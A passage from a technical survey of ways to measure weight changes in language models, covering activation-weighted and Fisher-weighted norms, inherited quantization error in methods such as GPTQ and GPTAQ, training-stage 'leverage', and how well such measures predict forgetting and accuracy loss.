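Putting a layer's new weights into the old model changes that layer's output by ΔW x. Restoring the layer's old weights in the new model removes ΔW x′ from its output. The procedure described earlier runs the old model, so it measures ΔW x. This makes it easy to compare many checkpoints, because they can all use the same C. Using x′ is better for explaining how one particular new model works, but each checkpoint then needs its own C.

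If ‖ΔW x‖ and ‖ΔW x′‖ are nearly equal on average, the choice between x and x′ has little effect on the size of the own part. If the two norms differ greatly, both are worth reporting.

The squared sizes of the two parts don't generally add up to the squared total, because the parts can reinforce or cancel each other:

E‖W′x′ − Wx‖² = E‖ΔW x′‖² + E‖W(x′ − x)‖² + 2E[(ΔW x′)ᵀW(x′ − x)].

*When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (Guo, 2026) gives an example with two layers of one weight each. Both weights and the input are 1. If rounding changes the weights to 1.1 and 0.9, the second layer receives 1.1 as its input. The second layer's own part of the output change is −0.1 × 1.1 = −0.11 and the inherited part is 0.1, so the final output changes by only −0.01. The activation-weighted norm of 0.11 correctly measures the effect of the second layer's weight change, but it is a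 poor measure of the change in the final output.

### Effective and propagating updates

Research on wide networks uses the same split to check whether training works equally well at every width. Haas and colleagues call ΔW x′ the effective update and W(x′ − x) the propagating update, where W is the layer's initial weight matrix. They want each to stay about the same size as the network gets wider. Checking only the sum could miss a layer whose own update is vanishing, because that layer can still inherit a large change from earlier layers.

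The two parts can scale differently. Everett, Xiao and colleagues explain why in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), using the inner product of two vectors with n coordinates each. The sum grows like √n if the coordinates are independent with mean zero, because the terms largely cancel, and like n if the vectors are correlated. This explains the 64-fold gap found earlier between a random change and a gradient step at a width of 4,096. The paper lets the degree of alignment differ between ΔW x, W(x′ − x) and the cross term ΔW(x′ − x), instead of assuming it in advance.

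One alignment measure divides the root mean square of ΔW x′ by the root mean squares of the entries of ΔW and x′. For a single token this equals √(nρ), where ρ is the ratio to random, so the measure is √n for a typical random change and n for a fully aligned one. Haas and colleagues warn that this measure can be misleading because it also depends on the rank that updates accumulate during training. The largest possible ρ for one input is n divided by the stable rank of ΔW, so ρ can fall as the stable rank rises, even if the strongest direction of ΔW stays aligned with that input.

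This distinction mattered in a dispute about learning rates. Wide networks train well at larger learning rates than the theory seemed to allow, and Everett's group suspected that weaker alignment was the reason. Haas's group used the spectral-norm measurements described earlier to rule this out as the main reason. They found that the usual loss function for language models keeps training stable even when the final layer's outputs grow with width.

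### Correcting for inherited quantization error

GPTQ works with inputs x′ that its earlier rounding has already altered. It compares W′x′ with Wx′, which isolates the layer's own part of the output change. This objective does not correct the inherited part, which can build up from layer to layer. Arai and Ichikawa (2025), in *Quantization Error Propagation*, identify this growth as a main limit of layer-by-layer quantization, especially at low precision.

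Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GPTAQ*, instead try to make W′x′ match the original output Wx. The weight change then has a second job, which is to cancel the inherited error. Without rounding, the best least-squares change is

ΔW = −W E[(x′ − x)x′ᵀ] C′⁻¹,

where C′ is the second-moment matrix of x′. Arai and Ichikawa's method, QEP, multiplies this correction by a strength α between 0 and 1 before rounding.

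Such corrections can make the activation-weighted norm a poor measure of quality. In the one-weight example, suppose the old weight is 2 and earlier rounding has raised the input from 10 to 12. Leaving the weight alone gives an activation-weighted norm of 0 but an output of 24 instead of 20. Lowering the weight to 1.67 gives a norm of 4 but restores the output to 20.

Li and colleagues tested the two corrections separately on LLaMA3-8B, with weights and activations in 4 bits. Accuracy is the average over six tasks.

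| Error corrected | WikiText perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (nearest rounding) | 9.91 | 65.5% |
| Own (GPTQ) | 7.80 | 67.1% |
| Inherited | 7.97 | 69.0% |
| Both (GPTAQ) | 7.36 | 69.6% |

Part of the accuracy gain comes from the order of the steps. GPTAQ rounds the activations before the weights, and GPTQ reaches 68.6% with the same order. The benefit varies between models. GPTAQ lowered perplexity from 9.44 to 6.94 on LLaMA3-70B, but only from 3.71 to 3.69 on LLaMA2-70B.

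Correcting the inherited part can increase the output error if that part was cancelling the layer's own error. In the two-layer example, full correction followed by the same rounding error of −0.1 moves the final output by −0.11 instead of −0.01. Guo uses this case to refute a published guarantee that QEP's correction never increases the output error.

Cancellation on this scale seems rare in practice. Guo measured the overlap between a layer's own error and its inherited error in two small language models, as a fraction of the squared inherited error that the correction can affect. The overlap never exceeded 0.07 in magnitude. If the rounding error stays the same, a half-strength correction does harm only above 0.75. QEP also improved perplexity in 53 of 60 published comparisons, and the seven exceptions were 2-bit models with perplexities above 1,000 with or without QEP.

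A bigger problem was that a correction that helped on the calibration tokens increased the error on other tokens in up to 12 of the 48 linear layers of Pythia-160M. In whole-model tests of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B at 4 bits, however, half-strength correction lowered perplexity on new text in all twelve tests. On WikiText, for example, it lowered Llama-3-8B's average perplexity from 8.26 to 8.03.

Some methods use only the own part. *QuaSAR* (2026) feeds the same altered input through a layer's original and quantized weights, then trains a small add-on to correct the difference. *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2026) uses each block's local error to decide how many bits to give it. The own part suits these purposes because it is the error that the layer's own weights introduce. Checking whether the layer's output is still close to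 the original requires measuring W′x′ − Wx.

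## Weighting by the effect on the model's output

The activation-weighted norm measures a change only at the layer's output, so it gives equal weight to output changes of equal size, even if later layers amplify one and shrink another. In the running example, with ΔW = diag(0.1, 1) and C = diag(100, 1), both outputs change by a mean square of 1. If the next layer multiplies the first output by 3 and the second by 0.1, the mean squared effects one layer later are 9 and 0.01.

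The output gradient g captures this difference. It is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to a layer's output at one token, and a single backward pass computes it for every layer. When a weight change moves the output by ΔW x, the loss changes by about gᵀΔW x. Averaging this number over tokens would be a mistake, because in a trained model the increases and decreases nearly cancel. Xu points out that this can happen even when individual predictions change a lot. It is better to square first and then average:

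E[(gᵀΔW x)²].

### Weighting tokens by their gradients

Xu assumes that, for a given input x and gradient length ‖g‖, the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction. With m outputs, the average then becomes

E[(gᵀΔW x)²] = (1/m) tr(ΔW C_g ΔWᵀ), where C_g = E[‖g‖² x xᵀ].

C_g is C with each token weighted by its squared gradient length, ‖g‖². Replacing x by ‖g‖x is the only change needed in code that computes C. If ‖g‖ is the same at every token, C_g is a multiple of C.

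The two matrices differ when the inputs are related to the gradients. The jth diagonal entry of C_g equals Cⱼⱼ times the mean of ‖g‖², plus the covariance between xⱼ² and ‖g‖². This difference may be important for massive activations. Xu suggests that first tokens and punctuation often combine huge inputs with almost no gradient, so C_g would limit their influence without a hand-chosen cap. The paper doesn't measure this in a real model.

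All of Xu's experiments use synthetic data for a layer with 96 inputs and 96 outputs. At 4 bits, ordinary GPTQ reduced both the gradient-weighted error and the unweighted output error to 17% of their values under nearest rounding. A version that used C_g and rescaled the input channels reduced the gradient-weighted error to 5% but the unweighted error only to 71%, so the two objectives can conflict. The experiment can't show which objective is better, because Xu scores both methods with C_g and deliberately gives the tokens very unequal gradients.

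*GuidedQuant* (Kim, El Halabi and colleagues, 2025) tested gradient weighting on Llama-2 models. It divides a layer's outputs into groups and computes one matrix per group, weighting each token by the average squared gradient of that group's outputs. With a single group, this matrix would be C_g times a constant. The table gives WikiText2 perplexity, which is 5.12 for the original 7B model and 3.12 for the 70B model.

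| Model | Bits per weight | C | Gradient-weighted matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 23.31 | 8.83 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3 | 5.89 | 5.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4 | 5.26 | 5.21 |
| Llama-2-70B | 2 | 5.23 | 5.04 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4 | 3.20 | 3.20 |

Gradient weighting made a large difference only for the smaller model at 2 bits. At 4 bits, C alone was nearly as good.

Kim and colleagues also tested SqueezeLLM, which uses squared gradients for individual weights but ignores correlations between weights. On Llama-2-7B it did slightly better than C alone at 3 bits (5.74 against 5.89) but much worse at 2 bits (39.58 against 23.31), so gradients are not a substitute for the off-diagonal entries of C.

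### Weighting the outputs as well

C_g still treats all of a layer's outputs alike. A two-sided weighting adds G = E[g gᵀ], the second-moment matrix of the output gradients:

tr(G ΔW C ΔWᵀ).

Setting G = I gives the squared activation-weighted norm. If G = diag(9, 0.01) in the opening example, the value is 9.01, nearly all of it from the first output.

The formula follows from writing (gᵀΔW x)² as tr(g gᵀ ΔW x xᵀ ΔWᵀ) and averaging g gᵀ and x xᵀ separately, which is exact if g and x are independent. Martens and Grosse (2015) introduced this approximation for the K-FAC optimizer in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*. They call it a "major approximation" that probably won't become exact under any realistic assumptions, but it reproduced the coarse structure of the exact matrix in a small network trained on images of digits. K-FAC also assumes that weight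 gradients in different layers are uncorrelated, according to *Efficient Approximations of the Fisher Matrix in Neural Networks* (2022).

A small example shows how each shortcut can fail. Suppose two tokens occur equally often in a layer's input. The first has x = (1, 0) and g = (4, 0), and the second has x = (0, 1) and g = (0, 2). Then C = diag(0.5, 0.5), while G and C_g both equal diag(8, 2). The table shows the effect of changing one weight by 1. The last column multiplies the C-weighted value by 5, which is the mean of ‖g‖² divided by m.

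| Weight changed | E[(gᵀΔW x)²] | C and G | C_g | C, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

Two of the weights have no effect on the loss, because whenever their input is active, the loss doesn't depend on their output. All three approximations fail to capture this. Real inputs and gradients are unlikely to be so closely related. Computing gᵀΔW x directly for each token avoids the problem and doesn't require C or G.

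The two-sided form is also unaffected by rescaling the outputs. If a rescaling T turns ΔW into TΔW, it also turns G into T⁻ᵀGT⁻¹, so T cancels in the trace. In the earlier example, multiplying the first output by 10 raised the activation-weighted value from 2 to 101. If G was originally I, it becomes diag(0.01, 1), and the two-sided value stays at 2. Weighting by C_g does not remove the dependence on output scale, because rescaling the outputs changes ‖g‖.

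Martens and Grosse compute the loss on targets drawn from the model's own predictions, whereas Kim and colleagues use the actual next token in the text. Only the first loss corresponds exactly to a change in the model's output distribution. In *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding*, Tseng, Sun and De Sa (2025) object that methods using the actual next token assume the model has been trained to convergence, which language models almost never are.

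Tseng and colleagues round weights with a two-sided objective. They fit the input and output matrices together, so the input matrix isn't exactly C. The table shows the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of the original and rounded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct models.

| Weighting used for rounding | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| C only, as in GPTQ | 0.356 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
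| GuidedQuant | 0.317 | 0.062 | 0.018 |
| Both sides, tokens treated as independent | 0.284 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| Both sides, whole-sequence gradients | 0.241 | 0.044 | 0.013 |

The last two rows differ because attention mixes tokens. A weight change acts at every token of a text, and its effects at different tokens can reinforce or cancel each other. Gradients computed over whole sequences include these interactions, but estimating them takes more data.

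Two-sided weighting reduced the divergence by about a third compared with weighting by C alone. Average accuracy on five tasks improved less, from 62.5% to 64.3% at 2 bits and from 69.4% to 69.8% at 4 bits. The original model's average was 69.8%.

Tseng and colleagues also compared the weightings with the exact matrix of second derivatives, which is better evidence of how well the weightings measure weight change. In the layers they show, both two-sided versions had a much higher cosine similarity with the exact matrix than C alone did. They found that the output matrix is approximately low-rank, so the model's predictions depend mostly on a limited set of output directions. G = I describes such a layer poorly because it weights all output directions equally.

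### The Fisher quadratic form for the whole model

A complete measure has to combine the changes in all layers. Put them into one long vector Δ. At a given position in the text, let p be the old model's distribution over the next token and let JΔ be the first-order change in the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Then

KL divergence ≈ ½ Var_p(JΔ),

where the variance is over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. Averaging the variance over positions gives the Fisher quadratic form, ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix.

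For example, if two tokens each have a probability of 50% and their logits change by 0.1 and −0.1, the variance is 0.01 and the divergence is about 0.005. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, the same change in logits gives a divergence of only about 0.0002. Adding the same number to every logit gives a divergence of zero, because the probabilities don't change.

The full form includes interactions between layers. In Guo's two-layer example, the rounding errors change the final output by 0.1 and −0.1 to first order. Adding their squared effects gives 0.02, but the effects cancel, so the full form gives zero.

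The activation-weighted norm follows from the full form by adding one assumption at a time:

| Measure | Added assumption |
|---|---|
| ΔᵀFΔ over all layers | The change is small |
| Sum of the Fisher forms of single layers | Effects of different layers are uncorrelated |
| E[(gᵀΔW x)²] in each layer | Effects at different tokens are uncorrelated |
| tr(G ΔW C ΔWᵀ) | g gᵀ and x xᵀ are uncorrelated |
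| tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ), times a constant | G is a multiple of the identity |

Gradient-weighted C comes from the third row by a different assumption, that g has no preferred direction.

The Fisher form measures how far predictions move, not whether they improve. In *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) look for the weight changes that most improve task performance for a fixed amount of this movement. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 300,000 science questions with answers but no reasoning, its predictions moved steadily further from the original model's. Its average reasoning score fell at first and never rose substantially above its starting value.

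### Leverage

Shiromani used the Fisher form to compare the stages of training in released language models. Shiromani computed JΔ, a Jacobian-vector product, with forward-mode automatic differentiation, which calculates a derivative alongside each intermediate value as the model runs. The computation takes about as long as three ordinary forward passes and doesn't require storing F.

An alternative is to add a small multiple of Δ to the weights, measure the divergence, and divide it by the square of the size of the weight change. Float32 rounding error sets a floor of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ on the measured divergence, so the result can be much too high when the weight change is tiny. In the worst case it was 72 times too high. The two methods agreed within 4% in 649 of 659 checks where the divergence was well above the floor.

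Shiromani defines leverage as the Fisher form of a change divided by its average for random changes of the same size at the same checkpoint:

leverage = (ΔᵀFΔ / ‖Δ‖²) / (tr(F)/d),

where d is the number of weights. This is the ratio to random with F in place of C, for the whole model at once. The main results use about 51,000 tokens of web text, chats, mathematics and code. The table covers Olmo-3-7B, Tülu-3-8B and Zephyr-7B.

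| Stage | Changes measured | Relative weight change | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 2 | 37–38% | 0.78–0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model | 5 | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| Reinforcement learning after DPO | 3 | 0.07–0.11% | 410–665 |
| DPO | 4 | 0.04–0.14% | 378–22,570 |

A weight change can have high leverage but a small total effect. Supervised fine-tuning and one maths reinforcement-learning run both started from the Olmo-3 base model, so their Fisher forms are directly comparable. The squared Frobenius norm of the supervised change is about 16,000 times that of the reinforcement-learning change, but its Fisher form is only about 130 times as large. So the Frobenius norm ranks the two changes correctly and greatly overstates the gap between their effects. The factor of 130 is rough, since the supervised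 run's 16% weight change is far too large for a second-order approximation to be reliable.

Most of the leverage of weight changes made after pretraining comes from coordination among their signs. Shuffling the signs, which on average leaves only the diagonal part, reduced the Fisher form to between a quarter and a third of its original value for supervised fine-tuning and to less than 1% for reinforcement learning and DPO. For Tülu-3's DPO change, the full form is 9,844 times the diagonal part, so a diagonal approximation would miss almost all of such a change's effect.

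### How leverage depends on distance and recipe

The released stages moved the weights by very different amounts, so Shiromani also trained models under controlled conditions. In the main fine-tuning runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, leverage fell as the weights moved further. In one supervised run, it dropped from 59 to 8 as the relative weight change grew from 0.14% to 0.60%. The squared norm grew about 18-fold, but the Fisher form only about 2.5-fold. Leverage declined more slowly for DPO, and it stayed between 200 and 320 in short reinforcement-learning runs. Leverage also fell with larger weight changes in supervised fine-tuning and DPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter model.

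Distance therefore explains only some of the spread in the table. At a relative change of 0.1%, DPO had 2 to 4 times the leverage of supervised fine-tuning. The Olmo-3 and Tülu-3 DPO changes also had 3 to 73 times the leverage of the controlled 7B runs whose weights moved equally far.

The training recipe can explain a gap like this. Shiromani repeated OLMo 2 1B's DPO stage twice with the published settings and got leverages of 1,447 and 1,504, compared with 1,452 for the released model. A simpler recipe from the same checkpoint gave only 237 to 311 at the same distance. The length-normalised loss and the batch size of 128 together accounted for most of the difference, and the training data accounted for a factor of about two. Training in bf16 without a master copy also lowered leverage by a factor of 1.8 to 7.3 at equal distance.

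### Prose, mathematics and code

In late pretraining, leverage is near 1 mainly on prose. Over stretches of 30,000 to a million steps in Olmo-3's main pretraining stage, it was between 0.6 and 1.5 on prose but between 0.6 and 25 on mathematics and code. Over the last 814 steps, it was 3.9 on chats, 15 on web text, 37 on code and 750 on mathematics.

A few positions dominate some of these averages. In the longer stretches, the top 1% of positions accounted for 21–72% of the Fisher form, while the median leverage stayed between 0.7 and 1.0. After pretraining, too, leverage depends on the text it is measured on. The maths reinforcement-learning run had a leverage of 4,356 on short worked problems and 235 on Wikipedia.

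Shiromani explains the value near 1 with a simple model of training noise. Random batches push the weights hardest along directions where the loss is steep, but the loss also pulls them back hardest there. For plain gradient descent these effects balance, so the weights fluctuate equally in every direction and the difference between two distant checkpoints resembles a random change. The noise model leaves out steady progress, which could explain the higher values on mathematics. For Adam, it predicts a value of 1 or less. Pythia-1.4B's leverage fits this over the last 16,000 steps of training, where it was 0.58, but it was 5.0 over the last 1,000.

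### Predicting the damage from dropped entries

The Fisher form also predicts how well a weight change survives DARE, which drops a random share p of the entries and rescales the rest. As with C, the expected damage depends only on the diagonal:

expected form of the error = (p/(1 − p)) Σ FᵢᵢΔᵢ².

Let κ be the full Fisher form of the change divided by its diagonal part, Σ FᵢᵢΔᵢ². The ratio of the damage to the effect of the whole change is then p/((1 − p)κ). Shiromani tested this on six released changes, measuring damage by the actual KL divergence. The table shows the results for two of them.

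| Change | κ | Share dropped | Predicted damage | Measured damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning | 474 | 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning | 474 | 90% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning | 474 | 99% | 21% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.4 | 50% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.4 | 90% | 49% | 53% |

Across all six, predictions below about 50% were right to within a factor of 2.1. Above about 100%, the formula is no longer accurate, but DARE has already failed by then. Changes with κ below about 6, which are typical of supervised fine-tuning that moves the weights a long way, reach this point by the time 90% of the entries are dropped.

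This supports the earlier explanation of why DARE can work where dropping entries by Wanda score fails. MetaMath-7B kept most of its accuracy with 95% of the entries dropped, but the formula gives less than 50% damage for it only if κ is above 38. Nobody seems to have measured κ for that model.

### The limits of the leverage results

Shiromani used only two or three random seeds for most controlled comparisons and one for each 7B run. The reproduction covers one DPO stage of a small model, and the controlled reinforcement-learning runs lasted 150 steps. The released checkpoints are in bf16, which erased many small changes, although this seems to have barely affected overall leverage. The Fisher form also can't detect directions along which the loss curves downwards.

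Shiromani's attempt to predict benchmark results was inconclusive. It registered two rules in advance for predicting whether a weight change would keep its accuracy gain when multiplied by 1.5. The rule based on how far the second-order approximation held was right for five of eight changes. The rule based on relative weight change was right for three of three on GSM8K and one of five on a harder maths test.

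There is strong evidence against using the Frobenius norm alone. Olmo-3's final reinforcement-learning stage for its reasoning model and Tülu-3's DPO stage changed the weights by nearly the same amount in Frobenius norm, 0.081% and 0.084%, but their leverages were 410 and 22,570. Leverage is how many times as far a change moves the model's predictions, in KL divergence, as a random change does.

Shiromani never computes tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ), the squared activation-weighted norm, so the results don't show how much of the leverage input weighting would capture. High leverage could come from a change that acts on high-energy inputs, from one that moves sensitive outputs, or from effects that add up across tokens and layers.

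Input weighting probably can't account for all the leverage of Tülu-3's DPO change, which was still 21,557 when compared with random changes that had the same norm in every matrix. With input weighting alone, the ratio to random in a linear layer can't exceed the layer's number of inputs, which is at most 14,336 in this model, so an average over layers can't exceed 14,336 either. Unless the embedding table is responsible, the outputs or the interactions must also contribute. Input weighting might still rank the training stages in the same order as leverage does. Computing the activation-weighted norm of the same released changes on the same text would show whether it does.

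### Cost and when to use each weighting

| Weighting | Computation | Storage per layer |
|---|---|---|
| C | Forward passes | n² numbers |
| C_g | Forward and backward passes | n² numbers |
| C and G | Forward and backward passes | n² + m² numbers |
| Full Fisher form | About three forward passes for each weight change | None |

G takes more memory than C in a model like Llama-3-8B, because layers that share the same C need separate G matrices. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the G matrices would take about 59 GB, compared with 33 GB for C. Tseng and colleagues needed about 30 GPU-hours to estimate both matrices for a 10-billion-parameter model from 64,000 sequences, but 2,000 sequences and one GPU-hour were enough for good rounding.

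The full Fisher form takes little compute for a single weight change. One pass over Shiromani's test texts took about 1.2 minutes for a 7B model on one H200 GPU, including the time to load the model. This gives only one number for the whole model, and each random baseline needs further passes. Setting Δ to zero outside one layer gives that layer's own value, but this requires a separate pass for each layer.

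C alone is enough to measure how a change affects one layer's output, or to compare mild roundings of the same layer. If the entries of ΔW are independent noise, the expected two-sided value is ‖ΔW‖_F² tr(C) tr(G)/(mn), so G adds only a constant factor within a layer. That factor differs between layers, so gradients are worth the extra computation when ranking layers by their effect on predictions. The full Fisher form is better for comparing whole checkpoints or training methods.

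Gradient weighting can also hide a change. The output gradients are usually close to zero when the model is almost certain of the next token, so even a large shift inside a layer adds little to the gradient-weighted value. A somewhat larger shift in the same direction might still alter the prediction. Keeping the activation-weighted norm and the Frobenius norm alongside any gradient-weighted value is therefore safer when the aim is to find hidden or unusual behaviour.

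## Checking the measure against forgetting and accuracy

People usually measure a weight change to find out whether the model has lost old abilities or become less accurate. An activation-weighted norm measures only how far one layer's output moves. Nobody seems to have compared it with the Frobenius norm as a predictor of forgetting on the same fine-tuned models. Several studies have tested measures closely related to the two norms, and the results depend heavily on which inputs the researchers used.

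### Forgetting in a small image model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under any training method. This required training thousands of models, so they used a three-layer network. They pretrained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured the loss of accuracy on clothing. In the digit task, any digit with the same parity as the one shown counted as correct, so many different output distributions could be fully correct.

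The experiment compared five fine-tuning methods: reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty, supervised training on each of two arbitrary choices of correct labels, and supervised training on correct labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model's predictions. Training at 15 learning rates and saving checkpoints along the way gave about 500 models per method. Each candidate predictor was scored by R², the share of the variation in forgetting explained by a quadratic curve fitted to that predictor.

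| Candidate | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the old model to the new, on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the reverse direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
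| Weight change, L1 (sum of absolute values) | 0.34 |

The candidates did not include the Frobenius norm or the activation-weighted norm. The L2 activation change is related to the activation-weighted norm, but it includes changes inherited from earlier layers. The same activation change also went with different amounts of forgetting under different training objectives, so the relation could be tighter than 0.55 within a single training method.

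Weighting a norm by data does not always make it a better predictor of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher-weighted norm on inputs from the old task, which are the right data for predicting forgetting, but it did no better than the spectral norm, which uses no data. Fisher-weighted norms normally keep only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so this one may have missed most of the effect of coordinated weight changes.

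Experiments support KL divergence in addition to the correlation. Supervised training on the labels closest to the original model's predictions caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training on outputs from a model trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning. The outputs the model learned to produce therefore mattered more than the training algorithm.

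KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71 in versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on maths, science questions or tool use. The researchers measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. They also compared the trained models' hidden representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with those of the original model. Among models with similar accuracy on the new task, similarity to the original was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training. A measurement on text unrelated to the training data could therefore distinguish the two training methods, although this similarity score measures how the paragraphs' representations relate to each other, not how far each one moved.

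### When the new task reveals little about the old one

Surprisingly, a measurement on the new task predicts losses elsewhere, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain this. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, analyse a simple case that shows when the prediction could fail. They freeze all of a network except its final linear layer, so the old task's predictions change by exactly ΔW x, where x is the final layer's input on the old task. If C is computed from those inputs, the activation-weighted norm equals the root mean squared change in the old predictions.

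Suppose the new task has one example, with input (1, 1), and its output must rise by 1. As in the ROME example, the smallest weight change that achieves this is (0.5, 0.5). This changes the output for an old input of (10, 0) by 5, but doesn't change the output for (10, −10). The new task's output rises by 1 whichever old input we consider, so measuring it can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one. Hidekel and Raviv derive a general formula for such changes in old predictions. On two image benchmarks, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity above 0.99.

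Their experiments also show that the total change in old predictions can be a poor guide to forgetting. On a sequence of five digit tasks, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 99.6 points without protection. With EWC, which penalises weight changes according to their diagonal Fisher values, it still fell by 99.5 points. A penalty on output changes along the few patterns most exposed to interference reduced the fall to 11.3 points. This penalty cut the drift along those patterns from 305 to 2, while the remaining drift rose slightly, from 143 to 147. An activation-weighted norm would add both kinds of drift together.

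*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the related point that limiting a language model's KL divergence on the current task prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old. The paper also proves a bound that uses the divergence on old-task text. The expected reward on the old task can't change by more than B√(H·KL/2), where B is the range of the reward, H is the number of tokens in an answer and KL is the average divergence per token. For rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 limits the change to 10 percentage points. At 0.01 the limit is 100 points, the full range of the reward, so the bound no longer constrains the change.

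### A weaker result on documents

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the KL result in a more realistic setting. They used several fine-tuning methods to train chat models to learn the content of either 5,000 invented news articles or 3,226 biomedical documents. The table shows the correlation between KL divergence on the training documents and the loss of ability on two benchmarks.

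| Model | Training documents | Following instructions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

In three of the eight cases, models that diverged more tended to forget less. But each correlation comes from only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the eight comes close. The study is a good reason not to assume that the 0.96 correlation found in the image model holds generally, but it is too small to show that the relation fails. Biomedical training also caused less forgetting overall, which left less variation to predict.

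The same weight change affected different skills very unevenly. After ordinary fine-tuning on the news articles, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct lost 25.4 points on maths and 14.9 on following instructions, but only 1.4 on BBH, a varied set of reasoning problems. The biggest losses were in skills that the developers' post-training had improved most. In three of the four models, the correlation between a skill's earlier gain and its later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98. No single number for the weight change could predict all of these losses. An activation-weighted norm can be computed separately on the inputs for each skill, but it is unknown whether the resulting values would match the pattern of losses.

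### Choosing between fine-tuned versions of CLIP

*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closer to the missing comparison between norms by comparing weight change with representation drift, a data-aware measure of changes in how the model represents images internally. CLIP matches images with text, so it can classify images into categories it was never trained to recognise. Fine-tuning it on one set of images can damage this ability.

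One test was limited to runs fine-tuned on DTD, a set of texture photographs, with validation accuracy within two points of the best. The run chosen by weight change had 23.0% retention, although another had 86.2%. The paper recommends ranking runs by representation drift, which requires a few hundred unlabelled images and can be measured after the first epoch.

This is good evidence that the plain size of a weight change can mislead someone choosing between models. It is only indirect evidence for the activation-weighted norm, since representation drift combines the changes from all layers. The experiments also covered only one model family and four image datasets. Moving the weights partway back to the original model restored retention, but the paper notes that this doesn't prove that representation drift causes forgetting.

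### Lower error and worse perplexity after pruning

Compression researchers have tested a measure closer to the activation-weighted norm, because many of their methods minimise the change in a layer's or block's output. An early cautionary study, *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (Shin et al., 2024), removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, then adjusted the rest to bring outputs closer to the original model's on 256 samples of C4.

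They adjusted the weights in stages: one layer at a time, one block at a time, one block at a time with inputs from the original model, and finally in overlapping pairs of blocks. The table gives the results for weights chosen using Wanda. Test error is the same output error measured on Wikipedia text, perplexity is the average over three datasets, and accuracy is the average over seven tasks.

| Unit adjusted | Calibration error | Test error | Perplexity | Accuracy |
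|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 3.56 | – | 9.77 | 54.2% |
| Block | 1.33 | – | 9.02 | 55.1% |
| Block, original inputs | 0.51 | 2.23 | 8.83 | 56.2% |
| Pairs of blocks, original inputs | 0.38 | 2.48 | 9.18 | 55.9% |

Perplexity and accuracy improved as calibration error fell to 0.51. The last step reduced calibration error by another quarter but made perplexity worse. It also raised test error, so measuring output error on fresh text would have revealed the problem. The same happened when Shin and colleagues chose the weights by magnitude or with SparseGPT. In OPT-125M, a much smaller model, the last step lowered both calibration and test error. They suggest that larger models overfit a small calibration set more easily.

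*A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) also found that adjusting units larger than half a block brought no further improvement across a wide range of calibration set sizes.

Accuracy was less predictable than perplexity. With SparseGPT, the calibration error fell by 87% over the four stages, from 2.86 to 0.37, but average task accuracy did not improve and fell slightly, from 55.5% to 55.1%.

### Reconstruction error and task accuracy

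Jiang and colleagues tested whether output error and accuracy improve or worsen together when only the calibration text changes. They quantized each of six models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, twice: once using general text from the Pile, and once using a mixture of Pile text and 80 documents made from the training sets of benchmark tasks. To make the errors comparable, they measured both versions of each model on the same 128 Pile samples. Accuracy is the average over ten tasks, and the last column counts the models in which one measure improved and the other got worse.

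| Method | Bits | Change in error | Change in accuracy (points) | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 3 | +7.8% | −0.04 | 4 of 6 |
| GPTQ | 3 | +3.9% | +0.23 | 2 of 6 |
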